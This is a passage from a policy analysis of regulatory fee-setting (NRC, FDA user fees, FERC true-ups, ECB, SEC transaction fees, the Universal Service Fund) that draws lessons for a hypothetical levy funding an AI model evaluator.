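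The fee swung this much even though the NRC has used an exclusion to steady it since fiscal 2019.

An exclusion worked better for research reactors and similar facilities, where only two of the 29 pay annual fees. The NRC widened the exclusion for fiscal 2026 to keep the charge fair and stable, and the annual fee rose only from $96,800 to $98,200. The fee stayed stable because taxpayers covered the excluded costs, not because of the formula.

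Even this steady fee didn't follow how much oversight the payers needed. The reactor at one of the two, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (a federal measurement laboratory), was shut down, so the NRC expected less oversight work and lowered its forecast of service fees from the two payers. Their annual fee still rose because their fee class received a larger share of the cost of transport packages.

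The balance between the two kinds of fee is also much less steady in small classes. The work papers report what share of each class's payments came from service fees:

| Class | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All classes | 25% | 26% |
| Operating power reactors | 26% | 26% |
| Research reactors and similar facilities | 94% | 76% |
| Uranium recovery | 54% | 87% |

### A secure income and an uncertain charge

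A residual fee gives the regulator a nearly certain income. If the NRC expects less billable work, or has fewer licensees, the formula raises the annual fee until the total again matches its recoverable costs. The guarantee has limits. It depends on the forecast of service fees, which make up 23% of the planned total, and on licensees being able and willing to pay. The record on the forecast is encouraging but thin. In fiscal 2025 the NRC expected service fees to supply 25.4% of its fee income, and they supplied 26%. (A percentage can't rule out a shortfall that affected both kinds of fee equally.)

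The formula gives the payer much less certainty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Finalizes Fee Rule to Increase Cost Certainty and Lower Barriers* (2026), the press release for the rule, offers companies pursuing nuclear projects more certainty about the cost of working with the agency. That certainty comes from new caps on service fees, which do not stabilize the residual. Reactor owners can still plan reasonably well because their class is large. Their final annual fee was within 0.3% of the $5.540 million estimated in the NRC's budget request. The uranium company is subject to the same kind of formula but had no such stability.

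An evaluation levy on five AI developers would be closer in number of payers to the fuel facilities class than to the reactor class. Suppose the evaluator charges a service fee for each model it tests and divides the rest of its costs equally among the developers as a residual levy. If developers postpone several releases and the evaluator expects $5 million less in service fees, each developer's levy rises by $1 million, less a fifth of whatever the evaluator saves on testing. A developer that had planned no release that year would pay the same increase but save nothing on service fees.

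## How the FDA adjusts its fee revenue for workload

The NRC calculates its fees from a new budget each year, whereas the FDA adjusts the previous year's target fee revenue by formula. For prescription drugs, Congress renews the formula every five years in a new version of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), and the current version expires in September 2027. The FDA pools the fees, which supplement tax money. The FDA's *Five-Year Financial Plan* states that they are not a fee for service, so paying for an application does not entitle a company to a set number of reviewers' hours.

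### From one year's target to the next

In its notice for fiscal 2025, the FDA (2024) gives the order of the steps:

1. Take the year's base revenue.
2. Raise it for inflation.
3. Add money for hiring and keeping scientific staff.
4. Adjust it for workload, through the "capacity planning adjustment".
5. Add a dollar amount for new posts, which Congress wrote into the statute.
6. Top up the reserve if it is too low.
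7. Add the direct costs of particular projects.

The money for new posts and projects pays for what the FDA promised at the last renewal, including 352 new employees over five years.

The published figures for fiscal 2026 allow a build-up in two blocks:

| Step | Fiscal 2026 ($m) |
|---|---|
| Base revenue | 1,434.4 |
| Inflation, hiring, workload and new posts | +81.0 |
| Reserve and direct costs | +40.6 |
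| Revenue target | 1,556.0 |

The target comes from *FDA's Annual Prescription Drug Fees Rise to Fund Reviews and Staffing*, PolicyRisk's summary of the FDA's notice. The summary puts expected revenue from program fees, which are charged yearly on approved products, at $1,244,830,400. These fees must supply 80% of total fee revenue.

The blocks come from comparing that target with the 2027 base of $1,515.4 million. In the biosimilar programme, the FDA sets the new base at the previous year's total, excluding any reserve adjustment. The prescription-drug figures fit the same rule if direct costs are also excluded. On that reading, $81.0 million of the 2026 adjustments carried over into the 2027 base and $40.6 million did not.

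Once an increase enters the base, it stays there until Congress resets the formula. If the FDA adds $10 million to the base for extra work one year, drug companies pay that $10 million, plus inflation, in each later year. This suits a regulator that hires permanent staff to do the work, but it suits the companies less well if the extra work goes away.

### Inflation

The FDA's fees for animal drugs follow a similar sequence on a much smaller scale, and FDA's *Animal Drug User Fee Rates and Payment Procedures for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) works through every step. The inflation formula has one part for pay and another for everything else:

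inflation = (growth in pay per post × pay's share of costs) + (growth in consumer prices × share of other costs)

For fiscal 2027 this gives:

(5.7330% × 54.3054%) + (3.1441% × 45.6946%) = 4.5500%

All four inputs are averages over fiscal 2023 to 2025. The FDA then compounds the result with the 8.96% inflation of the two previous years, and the combined adjustment raises the base from $33.5 million to $38.2 million.

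The pay figure is the cost of each full-time post, including benefits, and it can rise much faster than the total pay bill. In fiscal 2025 the number of posts at the FDA fell by 2.8% and the total pay bill rose by 2.2%, so the cost per post, which the formula uses, rose by 5.1%. This is right for a regulator that plans to keep the same number of staff, but it gives a shrinking regulator more money than it needs.

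Inflation probably explains most of the growth in prescription-drug revenue. The animal-drug figures imply a rate of about 4.4% a year for fiscal 2025 and 2026. At that rate, inflation accounts for about $63 million of the $81.0 million in the table above and leaves about $18 million for hiring, workload and new posts together. The workload adjustment can therefore have been at most a small part of the 2026 increase. These estimates are rough, since the prescription-drug programme may weight pay differently.

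### From the target to the charges

Application fees have to bring in 20% of the prescription-drug target and program fees the other 80%. Dividing each share by the expected number of payments gives the charge:

| Fiscal 2026 | Revenue ($m) | Expected payments | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application fees | 311.2 | About 66.5 full fees | $4,682,003 |
| Program fees | 1,244.8 | 2,815 products | $442,213 |

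The 66.5 is the revenue divided by the charge, so it measures payments rather than work. An application that needs no clinical data is charged half the fee, so two of those count as one full fee. The FDA also has to review applications that bring in no fee. Its rules exempt most applications for rare-disease drugs and most resubmissions of an application whose fee has already been paid, and a small firm can get a waiver for its first application.

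Program fees are steadier. A company owes one for each product (strictly, each strength of a drug) on the market under an approved application on October 1, up to five per application. Few drugs enter or leave the market within a year, so the FDA knows roughly how many fees will be due before it sets the rate.

The split limits how much revenue the FDA loses when it overestimates the number of applications. If applications came in 20% below forecast, the FDA would lose $62 million, or 4% of its target.

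The FDA estimates the number of paying applications using a ten-year average, according to Lachman Consultants' *PDUFA User Fees Announced for 2027 Gulp* (2026). A long average keeps the fee steady but makes it slow to respond to changes in the number of applications. If a year with 20 more paying applications than usual replaces a usual year in the average, the average rises by two and the application fee falls by about 3%.

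Lachman Consultants suggest staff cuts at the FDA and a recovery in the number of paying applications as possible reasons why both charges fell for fiscal 2027. Staff cuts could lower the target if unspent money built up in the reserve. But with a fixed split, a lower target reduces both charges by the same percentage, whereas the application fee fell by 1.7% and the program fee by 5.7%. The expected number of products must therefore have grown about 4% more than the expected number of applications. Unless the FDA set its target below the base, it expected at least 2,908 paying products, 93 more than the year before. If inflation had raised the base by 4.55%, as in the animal-drug programme, and the base had not otherwise changed, the number would be about 3,040.

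The animal-drug programme uses the same division but has very few applicants. The FDA expects 5.8 applications at the full fee and 9.2 at half, equivalent to 10.4 full fees. Application fees supply 20% of the programme's $32.3 million target, so each full fee is $621,692. Losing one full-fee application costs the programme 1.9% of its income, but would cost 9.6% if application fees supplied all of it. An AI evaluator that expected ten models a year would have good reason to copy this split.

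### Counting submissions

From 2002, the prescription-drug programme measured its workload by counting submissions, weighting each type and comparing the result with a base period. The animal-drug programme still works this way:

workload change = sum over types of (weight × percentage change in the average number received)

The weight is the share of review work that a type of submission took up over the latest five years. For fiscal 2027 the FDA calculated:

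| Submission | Average in base period | Latest average | Change | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drug applications | 11.8 | 12.0 | +1.69% | 0.0434 | +0.07% |
| Supplements with safety or efficacy data | 8.4 | 9.0 | +7.14% | 0.0291 | +0.21% |
| Manufacturing supplements | 369.2 | 349.2 | -5.42% | 0.2117 | -1.15% |
| Study submissions | 143.6 | 134.2 | -6.55% | 0.5911 | -3.87% |
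| Study protocols | 136.4 | 134.8 | -1.17% | 0.1248 | -0.15% |
| Total | | | | | -4.88% |

Measured workload fell by almost 5%, even though the FDA received more new drug applications and more supplements with safety or efficacy data. Most of the work is reviewing studies that companies submit while a drug is still in development, and there were fewer of those. A formula that counted only applications would have shown an increase in workload.

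The comparison is heavily smoothed because its two five-year periods overlap in all but seven months. The base period runs from October 2020 to September 2025, and the latest period runs from May 2021 to April 2026. A small change in the averages can therefore hide a large change in recent work. Companies submitted 47 fewer studies from October 2025 to April 2026 than from October 2020 to April 2021, and the usual number for seven months is about 80.

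The comparison can also miss slow growth. If work grew steadily at 5% a year, comparing these two periods would show an increase of only 2.9%. The FDA can't add money until the measure has exceeded 3% in two fiscal years of the current programme. If the base period moves forward each year, as these dates suggest, growth of 5% a year would never trigger an adjustment, even though the FDA would have 28% more work after five years.

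The bigger weakness is that the formula measures the number of submissions and not how long each one takes to review. The weights add up to one, so they only decide how much each type of submission counts. If every review took a fifth longer but the number of submissions of each type stayed the same, every percentage change would be zero, and so would the adjustment. A similar formula for an AI levy would miss the extra cost if each new model needed longer tests.

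### Forecasting staff hours

The capacity planning adjustment is an attempt to measure the work directly. At the 2017 renewal the FDA promised to set up a planning team and modernise its time records, and once the team was in place the new adjustment replaced the old one. The FDA plan traces the current list of activities to the fee notice for fiscal 2021. In outline, the calculation is:

extra hours = (forecast submissions × hours per submission) - hours current staff can supply

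adjustment = (extra hours / working hours per post) × cost per post

The FDA adjusts its fee revenue for workload by type of work. The 2022 renewal let it add more types where feasible, including more kinds of formal meetings with companies and reviews of safety studies after approval. Some of that work arrives years after a company pays the application fee, and a count of applications would leave it out.

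In a hypothetical year, a regulator receives 90 applications, the same number as the year before, but its time records show that each now takes 2,700 hours instead of 2,400. A count-based formula would make no adjustment because the number of applications is unchanged. Under a formula based on hours, the extra 27,000 hours would require 18 more people at 1,500 hours per post. At $202,515 each, the average cost of an FDA post in fiscal 2025, the adjustment would be about $3.6 million before overhead.

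Time records show how long reviewers spent, which isn't always how long they needed. A forecast based on these records will understate the staff required if a short-staffed office rushes its reviews, and overstate it if an office works slowly. Counts are cruder, but an outsider can check them. The hours come from the agency that gets the money, so an independent review is more important.

The FDA committed to a third-party evaluation of how the programme managed its resources in fiscal 2018. Under the current agreement it also promised to hire an independent contractor to evaluate its capacity planning, and to use the findings to improve the adjustment. Such an evaluation would be most useful if it reported how much the forecast hours for each type of work differed from the hours staff later recorded. Without that comparison, the case for forecasting depends on the weaknesses of counting,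 because there is no record of how accurate the forecasts are.

There is some evidence on forecasts of the number of submissions, which is easier to predict than the hours each one takes. Lachman Consultants' *GDUFA Fees Announced for FY 2027* (2026) reports that about 624 generic-drug applications were forecast for fiscal 2026 and 580 were received over the past year, a shortfall of 7%. If each of the 44 missing applications would have brought in the fiscal 2026 fee of $358,247, the FDA lost about $15.8 million, or 2.5% of that year's base revenue. Any error in forecasting the hours per application would add to this. A regulator with only ten cases a year should expect larger percentage errors, since a single postponed case would put its forecast off by 10%.

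### How far workload can move the target

Higher workload can raise the revenue target in the animal-drug programme, but the target cannot fall below the inflation-adjusted base. The adjustment for fiscal 2027 was therefore zero, although measured workload fell by 4.88%. Without the floor, that fall would have cut the target by about $1.9 million.

The prescription-drug adjustment also seems to respond more to increases in workload than to decreases. The FDA describes it as a response to "sustained" changes in workload and as its main way of getting more money when work increases, but gives no comparable account of what happens when work declines. A reasonable argument for the asymmetry is that a regulator that dismisses trained reviewers in a quiet year may be unable to replace them in a busy one. But if the base rises in busy periods and never falls, payers end up funding capacity for the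 busiest period so far.

Payers do get some money back through the legal limit on the FDA's reserve. The FDA made no cut for workload in its animal-drug revenue target for fiscal 2027, but it reduced the target by $5.8 million because the money left in its reserve exceeded that limit. A fall in workload can therefore reduce fees eventually, after the regulator has collected more than it needed.

The generic-drug programme uses capacity planning rather than weighted counts. Its base for fiscal 2026 was the full target from the previous year, according to the FDA (2025), and the base grew by 5.0% between 2026 and 2027. If inflation was again about 4.4%, that leaves roughly 0.6%, or $4 million, for any workload adjustment in fiscal 2026. The amount itself therefore seems to have been small, whereas the animal-drug programme limits its adjustment with a threshold and a two-year wait.

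These rules differ in how long the fee adjustment lags behind the workload. A two-year wait protects payers from paying permanently for a temporary surge. But the regulator then gets no extra money from the adjustment in the year of the surge, when it is busiest, and has to rely on its reserve or let a queue build up. An adjustment based on a forecast can provide the money sooner if the forecast is right.

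### Why a charge can fall when volume rises

Because the FDA sets the target before it divides by the number of payments, the charge depends on which of the two grows faster:

new charge / old charge = (new target / old target) / (new payments / old payments)

If the revenue target grows by 5% and the number of payments by 12%, the fee falls by 6.3%. Something similar happened with biosimilars in fiscal 2027. RAPS reports that base revenue rose by 5.2%, from $56.0 million to $58.9 million, while the application and program fees each fell by 6.3%.

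RAPS also reports more biosimilars in development. The FDA expects to collect a development fee on 178 of them, up from 150. Each fee is only $10,000, so the extra 28 bring in $280,000, about half of 1% of the base, which is too little to explain the lower charges. The decrease must come mainly from growth in the number of applications and approved products, or from an adjustment that lowered the target. Lachman Consultants favour growth in applications as the explanation. If later adjustments left the target growing in line with the base, the number of larger payments, those for applications and approved products, must have risen by about 12%.

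When the charge falls because volume has risen, the FDA has less money for each paying case. If the workload adjustment kept pace with the number of applications and products, the target would grow with them, and the charge would rise only with inflation. The FDA may be able to manage with less money per case, since rules and computer systems cost much the same for 12% more cases, but it may also fall behind. A lower charge alone therefore doesn't show that each review costs less.

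Biosimilar fees are also much less stable than the recent cuts suggest. *FDA unveils FY 2026 user fee rates* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports an 18% cut for fiscal 2026 that followed a 44% rise. After a further 6.3% cut, the fee was still about 11% above its level before the rise. A company planning a biosimilar several years ahead would have had trouble budgeting for the fee, even though the law had not changed.

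The generic-drug fees moved in the opposite direction. For fiscal 2027 the FDA expects 586 applications, 6% fewer than the 624 forecast for 2026, which Lachman Consultants sees as the likely reason the application fee rose. Dividing a 5% larger revenue target by 6% fewer applications would have raised the fee by nearly 12%, but it rose by only 4.9%, so something else seems to have limited the increase. A reserve adjustment may have reduced the target, since the law requires the FDA to lower generic fees when it holds more than 12 weeks of spending in reserve.

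Changes in the base can be a poor guide to what firms will pay. The base for over-the-counter drugs rose by 11.5% in fiscal 2027, but the yearly charge for a manufacturing plant rose by 150%, from $19,188 to $47,891. If the revenue target rose only as much as the base, the number of paying plants must have fallen by more than half. Otherwise, a later adjustment accounts for most of the rise. The two fees for asking the FDA to change the rules on these drugs each rose by 4.61%, roughly in line with inflation.

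Nearly all medical device fees rose by the same 10%, because each is a fixed fraction of the full application fee. When one type of submission becomes rarer, the fee for every type goes up a little. For prescription drugs, each type of fee instead raises a fixed share of total revenue, so a shortage of applications raises only the application fee, and the owners of approved products pay no more. This confines the effect of a bad forecast to the kind of payer whose numbers changed, which can be harsh when there are few of them.

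### What the 2027 renewal would change

The FDA's authority to charge fees on prescription drugs, generics and biosimilars expires on September 30, 2027, and Congress must pass new legislation to renew it. The authority for animal-drug fees expires a year later. The FDA published its proposed prescription-drug agreement for fiscal 2028 to 2032 on August 14, 2026, after negotiating with industry for more than a year. Mondaq's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026) gives the timetable: a public meeting on September 16, written comments until October 16, and a final version for Congress by January 15, 2027.

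The PDUFA VIII proposal would change how the FDA sets fees and manages its resources, according to Mondaq's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). The main changes to who pays are a new fee for some supplements and fee incentives for companies that run clinical trials in the United States. Public debate has focused on other issues, such as rare diseases and manufacturing problems, which BioSpace's *Rare disease reform, CMC risk, reshoring US trials top of mind* emphasized in its preview of the September meeting.

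A supplement is a request to change an approved application, for instance to add a new use for the drug. Companies currently pay no fee for supplements, although the FDA has to review them. The new fee would apply to supplements that add a use outside rare diseases. If Congress left the revenue target alone, the fee would raise no extra money, because each dollar from supplements would replace a dollar from other fees. It would shift costs towards companies that keep adding uses for their existing drugs.

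A discount offered as an incentive raises the full fee, because the FDA still has to collect the same total. Suppose half of the 66.5 applications expected in fiscal 2026 had received a 20% discount for running their trials in the United States. The FDA would have had to collect $311.2 million from the equivalent of 59.8 full fees, so the full fee would have risen by 11% to $5.2 million. The discounted applicants would have saved 11% rather than 20%, and the other applicants would have covered that saving by paying 11% more.

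The generic-drug proposal would reduce or remove fees for plants in the United States, according to Holland & Knight's *FDA Releases Draft GDUFA, PDUFA Commitment Letters* (2026). Foreign plants already pay $15,000 more than domestic ones. The FDA expects 156 domestic plants making finished generic drugs to pay $230,033 each in fiscal 2027. If they paid nothing and the revenue target stayed the same, the remaining payers would have to pay another $35.9 million, about 5% of the programme's base revenue.

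## Annual true-ups and rates that reset themselves

When a forecast proves wrong, a regulator can correct the error by changing what it bills later. A true-up is a later charge or credit that makes up the difference between what the regulator collected and what it spent. The rule is:

next year's target = next year's planned cost - balance carried from this year

A surplus is a positive balance and lowers the target. A shortfall is a negative balance and raises it.

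When eight cases arrive instead of ten, the imaginary regulator that charges $1 million per case falls $1.6 million short. What happens next depends on the device it uses:

- A true-up raises next year's target from $10 million to $11.6 million.
- A reserve absorbs the $1.6 million, and the target stays at $10 million.
- A workload adjuster ignores the loss and looks at the work to come. If the regulator expects eight cases again, the target falls to $9.6 million, the cost of a year with eight cases.

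After a quiet year, then, a true-up and a workload adjuster pull in opposite directions. A regulator that used both would need $11.2 million from eight cases, or $1.4 million each, which is 40% more than the year before. (The NRC's billing adjustments look like a true-up, but they only allow for invoices that licensees pay late.)

### Correcting the next bill

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity transmission and pipelines in the United States, recovers 100% of its annual appropriation through annual charges and filing fees. To set the electricity charge, FERC takes the cost of its electricity programme, subtracts filing fees and the costs related to the federal agencies that market power, and bills the remainder to utilities that provide transmission service (FERC, 2007).

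FERC can bill from estimates, but the charges may only reimburse the government for the commission's expenses, according to FERC (2000). The statute, *42 USC 7178*, therefore requires FERC to correct two kinds of error after each fiscal year: any over- or under-recovery of its total costs, and any overcharge or undercharge of an individual payer. FERC recalculates the old year's charges and adjusts each utility's next bill by the difference.

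The two corrections can go in opposite directions. Suppose FERC estimates costs of $100 million and bills a utility $4 million for a 4% share. Costs turn out to be $105 million, but the utility's correct share was 3.8%, so it owed $3.99 million. The utility gets $10,000 back even though the industry as a whole paid too little.

Correcting individual bills takes more administration, and the corrections can also contain mistakes. FERC told companies in its *Letter to Regulated Entity* that it had misallocated both the filing fees it collected in fiscal 2005 and those it expected in fiscal 2006. Their true-up credits for fiscal 2005 had been too small and their fiscal 2006 charges too high, so FERC had to work out what it owed each company.

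A regulator also has to decide when to stop accepting corrections to an old year's figures. If one utility reports too little transmission, it pays less and the others pay more. After a court sent back a dispute with Westar Energy, FERC let that company correct its figures late. But it limited future late corrections to under-reporting found by FERC's own audits, so a utility that discovers too late that it reported too much will not get a refund.

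The payers may need true-ups of their own. The New York Independent System Operator (NYISO), which runs the state's electricity grid, passes its FERC bill on to the users of its market. It has to estimate the bill first:

| Year from October | Estimate ($m) | FERC's bill ($m) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 16.300 | 15.195 | -6.8% |
| 2022 | 16.000 | 16.763 | +4.8% |

NYISO's *FERC Fee Calculations for 2021-2022* provides for a credit of $1.12 million, including interest, over the second half of 2022. *FERC Fee Calculations for 2022-2023* instead provides for a charge of $570,302 over six months, which is the $762,700 difference less $192,398 in interest. Including interest is fairer, because otherwise a payer that overpaid has given the regulator (or here the grid operator) an interest-free loan.

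### Billing after the year is over

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises banks in the euro area, used to apply the true-up rule above almost exactly. *Decision (EU) 2016/661 of the European Central Bank* (2016) set that year's fees at the estimated costs for 2016, adjusted for the surplus or deficit from 2015. The ECB still set fees in advance for 2019, when they totalled €576,020,336, according to *Decision (EU) 2019/685 of the European Central Bank* (2019).

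Since the 2020 fee period, the ECB has waited to set each year's fees until it closes its accounts for that year. The fees cover actual costs, which it doesn't know before then, according to its *Total annual fees* page. Those costs were €680,637,866 for 2024, according to *Decision (EU) 2025/507 of the European Central Bank* (2025). Fee income for 2025 was €690 million, according to Disruption Banking, a financial news site.

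A bill for costs already incurred contains no forecast to correct later. The regulator can also divide those costs among the firms it was supervising at the time. The ECB attributes €651.4 million of its 2024 costs to significant banks, which it supervises directly, and €29.2 million to smaller banks, which it supervises indirectly.

The drawback is a long wait for the money. According to the ECB's *Email to all fee debtors concerning fee period 2025* (2025), the ECB would publish the 2025 total in March 2026 and issue notices in May, and banks would have 35 days to pay. The ECB waits about 17 months to recover what it spends in January 2025. If it spends a steady €690 million a year, it has spent roughly €1 billion by the time the banks pay in June 2026, counting all of 2025 and more than five months of 2026.

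A central bank can finance that. A new AI evaluator with a budget of $50 million would need about $73 million in loans or public money to bill on the same timetable, and more if its spending were growing.

The banks finish the year without knowing what they owe for it. To help them budget, the ECB publishes an estimate for the current year alongside the final total for the previous one. The accuracy of that estimate no longer affects the ECB's income.

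### Resetting the rate during the year

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US securities markets, tries to hit its target within the year. Stock exchanges pay it a fee on the value of the securities sold on them, and the law requires a rate that is reasonably likely to bring in the SEC's appropriation for that year. Once Congress has passed the budget, the SEC calculates:

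new rate = (appropriation - fees already collected) / expected sales in the rest of the year

The budget for fiscal 2025 became law on March 15, 2025, and set the target at $2,188,658,000. A new rate takes effect 60 days after the budget does, so the SEC had to keep charging the old rate of $27.80 per million dollars of sales until May 14. According to the SEC's *Order Making Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Adjustments to Transaction Fee Rates* (2025), it expected to have collected $3,523,193,571 by then, 61% more than its target. The formula gave a rate of -$23.40 per million. The SEC has no way to charge a negative fee, so it set the new rate at zero.

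Sales then went free for almost eleven months. Congress passed the next budget in February 2026, and the SEC's *Order Making Fiscal Year 2026 Annual Adjustments to Transaction Fee Rates* (2026) set a rate of $20.60 from April 4. The SEC's fee calculation runs from September to August, so sales early in the year and sales late in the year were treated very differently:

| Fee year | Sales before the reset | Rate per $1m | Sales after the reset | Rate per $1m | Single rate that would have met the target |
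|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $126.7 trillion | $27.80 | $57.1 trillion | $0.00 | $11.91 |
| 2026 | $151.6 trillion | $0.00 | $104.1 trillion | $20.60 | $8.40 |

Sellers who traded early in 2025 paid more than the whole year's cost. In 2026, sellers paid nothing on about 59% of the year's expected sales, and those who traded in the last five months paid the full cost.

The SEC's formula corrects errors only within a year, so it isn't a full true-up. The 2026 calculation started from the whole $2,149 million appropriation, without subtracting the expected $1,335 million excess from 2025. Under the true-up rule, the target would have been about $814 million and the rate from April $7.82 instead of $20.60.

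The catch-up rate could cause the next overshoot. The SEC set the $20.60 rate to collect a year's budget in five months, but the SEC (2026) said it will stay in force until 60 days after the fiscal 2027 appropriation becomes law. Over a full year at the 2026 sales volume, it would raise about $5.3 billion. If trading continued at the pace forecast for summer 2026 and the appropriation stayed the same size, the SEC would reach its target around the end of January 2027. For the rate to end by then, Congress would have to pass the budget by about the end of November 2026, unless the SEC made a mid-year adjustment, which the law requires in some circumstances.

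Better forecasting wouldn't solve this, because most of the delay comes from the budget. The forecasts are also not very accurate. The SEC fits its model to 120 monthly observations, and in April 2025 it predicted average sales of $761 billion a day through August. The averages in its 2026 order imply sales of about $940 billion a day later in 2025, roughly 24% higher, though the periods only partly overlap. An AI evaluator would have far less data on model releases.

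Developers could also time their releases to avoid an AI evaluation levy. Suppose the levy applied to each release and dropped to zero once it had met the year's target. A developer planning an October release might wait until December if it saw that the target was nearly met. If several developers waited, the target would take longer to meet and the evaluator would have a queue at the end of the year.

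### When a busy year falls to a quiet one

A true-up corrects a shortfall through later bills, so it provides no cash in the year the shortfall occurs. FERC can wait because Congress appropriates its budget and the fees go to the Treasury, which means taxpayers cover the shortfall until the next bills. An independent evaluator without that backing would have to borrow, hold a reserve or cut its testing when it had the most to test.

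The lag can also make a levy move the wrong way. Suppose the imaginary regulator charges its five firms a levy, plans on ten cases every year, and in fact gets twelve and eight in turn. All amounts are in millions of dollars:

| Year | Cases | Target and receipts | Spending | Closing balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 10.0 | 10.4 | -0.4 |
| 2 | 8 | 10.4 | 9.6 | +0.4 |
| 3 | 12 | 9.6 | 10.4 | -0.4 |
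| 4 | 8 | 10.4 | 9.6 | +0.4 |

From the second year on, firms pay the most in quiet years and the least in busy ones. A constant levy of $10 million would have kept the balance between -$0.4 million and zero, so the true-up has doubled the swing in the balance.

If the regulator instead got twelve cases every year, the constant levy would fall short by another $0.4 million each year. With the true-up, the total shortfall would stay at $0.4 million. True-ups therefore work well when a forecast is persistently too low, but badly when a single year is unusual. Spreading the correction over three years would reduce the swings in the levy, but the regulator would carry the balance for longer.

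A second problem arises when the payers change between the two years. Suppose testing costs more than the regulator expected, and it ends the year $2 million short. It plans to spend $10 million next year, so its target is $12 million. After a $2 million surplus, the target would be $8 million. Each firm's levy, in millions of dollars, would be:

| Payers next year | No balance to correct | After a $2m shortfall | After a $2m surplus |
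|---|---|---|---|
| The same five firms | 2.00 | 2.40 | 1.60 |
| Four, because one left | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| Six, because one joined | 1.67 | 2.00 | 1.33 |

After a shortfall, the firm that leaves avoids the $400,000 it would have owed by staying, and each of the other four pays an extra $100,000. A newcomer pays about $333,000 towards a year in which it had no models to test. After a surplus, the leaver forfeits a $400,000 refund, and the newcomer gets a discount paid for by its competitors. A firm that is thinking of leaving therefore has a reason to do so after a shortfall. Few companies would quit frontier AI over $400,000, but a company might time a merger or a change in corporate structure around a larger sum.

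Keeping a separate balance for each firm, as FERC does, largely solves this. The regulator would charge each of the five original firms $400,000 for the shortfall, send the departing firm a final bill and charge the newcomer only its share of the new year's costs. But it can't collect a final bill from a firm that has gone bankrupt. It could require a deposit or a guarantee from every payer, or accept that the remaining firms will sometimes cover the loss.

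### How a rate climbs when its base shrinks

A regulator can also recalculate its rate every few months from projected costs and revenue, instead of fixing it for the year. The US Universal Service Fund works this way. It spends about $8 billion a year on rural networks and on discounts for low-income households, schools and health centres. Telecoms companies pay for it with a percentage of their interstate and international revenue. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets that percentage, the "contribution factor", every quarter.

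In outline the factor is projected cost divided by projected revenue. The full formula has two corrections:

factor = cost / ((revenue - cost) × 0.99)

Companies add their contributions to customers' bills, and the money they collect counts as revenue. The FCC subtracts the cost from revenue so that companies don't pay contributions on their contributions. The 0.99 allows for 1% of contributions that it expects never to collect. The FCC's *Proposed Third Quarter 2026 Universal Service Contribution Factor* (2026) gives the figures:

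$2.003bn / (($7.222bn - $2.003bn) × 0.99) = 38.8%

The companies pay about 28% of their revenue rather than 38.8%, because the fund's administrator, the Universal Service Administrative Company (USAC), applies a discount for the contributions included in that revenue.

The formula also contains a true-up. The FCC subtracted $149 million for earlier periods from the quarter's projected spending of $2,152 million. Each payer also has its own true-up. USAC's *2026 FCC Form 499-A/Q True Up* compares the revenue a company projected in its quarterly filings with the revenue it reported for the year.

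The factor has risen even as the cost has fallen:

| Quarter | Cost ($bn) | Revenue ($bn) | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2021 | About 2.13 | 9.517 | 29.1% |
| January to March 2026 | 2.061 | 7.604 | 37.6% |
| July to September 2026 | 2.003 | 7.222 | 38.8% |

The first row takes its revenue and factor from the Benton Institute's *Proposed Fourth Quarter 2021 Universal Service Contribution Factor* (2021), and its cost is calculated from those two figures. The second row comes from the FCC's *Proposed First Quarter 2026 Universal Service Contribution Factor* (2025). Between the first and last rows, the cost fell by about 6% and revenue by 24%. If revenue had stayed at its 2021 level, the factor would have dropped to about 27%.

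Because the formula subtracts the cost from revenue, the factor rises faster than revenue falls. If revenue fell by another 10% and the cost stayed at $2.003 billion, the factor would rise from 38.8% to 45.0%, an increase of 16%.

USAC announced a proposed factor of 48.3% for the first quarter of 2027, the third record in a row after 38.8% and then 42% in the last two quarters of 2026 (Neenan 2026, *USF Contribution Factor to Hit Record 48.3% in First Quarter of 2027*).

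A shrinking base is unlikely to explain all of that jump. If costs had stayed the same, revenue would have had to fall by 14% in two quarters to cause it, compared with 5% in the two quarters before. One-off credits had been holding the factor down. For the third quarter of 2026, the FCC applied $125 million of unused money to the schools programme, on top of the $149 million for earlier periods. Without those two credits, the factor would have been about 46.6%. A credit lowers the rate only in the quarter that receives it, so the rate jumps back when the money runs out.

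Frequent resets also make the charge hard to predict. USAC's *Contribution Factors* shows that the rate companies pay rose from 29.2% to 34.5% between the third and fourth quarters of 2023, an 18% increase.

A higher factor may also shrink the base further. Companies can pass the charge on to customers as a separate line on the bill, up to the full factor, so customers have a reason to switch to services that don't contribute. Broadband Breakfast's *Universal Service Fund Contribution Factor Projected at 37.6% in 2026* (2025) points out that the fund now mainly supports broadband but still draws its money from voice services. The formula can cover the fund's costs only as long as enough revenue remains subject to the charge.

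At these rates, some fixed numbers in the rules no longer work as intended. A company that earns less than 12% of its combined interstate and international revenue from interstate services contributes only on the interstate part. The FCC meant this exception to protect companies from owing more than they earn from interstate services. But a company with $100 million of combined revenue, 15% of it interstate, doesn't qualify and would owe about $28 million, which is more than the $15 million it earns from interstate services. The FCC acknowledges that this can happen and tells such companies to ask for a waiver.

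(The factor also faces a legal challenge. A federal appeals court ruled in October 2026 that the FCC had lacked authority to create USAC, and threw out the factor for the last quarter of 2025, in an opinion by Clement (2026), in *Consumers' Research v. Federal Communications Commission*.)

An AI evaluation levy on revenue would have the same weakness if the law defined revenue narrowly. If the levy covered only what developers earn by selling access to their models, a developer that instead used its models in its own search engine or office software would pay less, even though the evaluator would still have to test them. The rate for everyone else would go up. Counting revenue from any product that uses a frontier model would be safer, although developers and the regulator would then argue about how much of an office suite's revenue comes from the model.

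A rate that resets itself can hide rising costs while the base grows. If an evaluator's budget grew by 50% and the developers' revenue doubled, the rate would fall by a quarter. Developers might not look closely at the budget until their revenue stopped growing.

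## Operating reserves and carryover

A true-up recovers a shortfall only after the year has ended, so the regulator needs another way to pay its staff in the meantime. Carryover is unspent fee money that the regulator may keep and use in later years. An operating reserve is carryover that a regulator sets aside to cover shortfalls, and agencies usually measure it in weeks of spending.

### Money held and money free to spend

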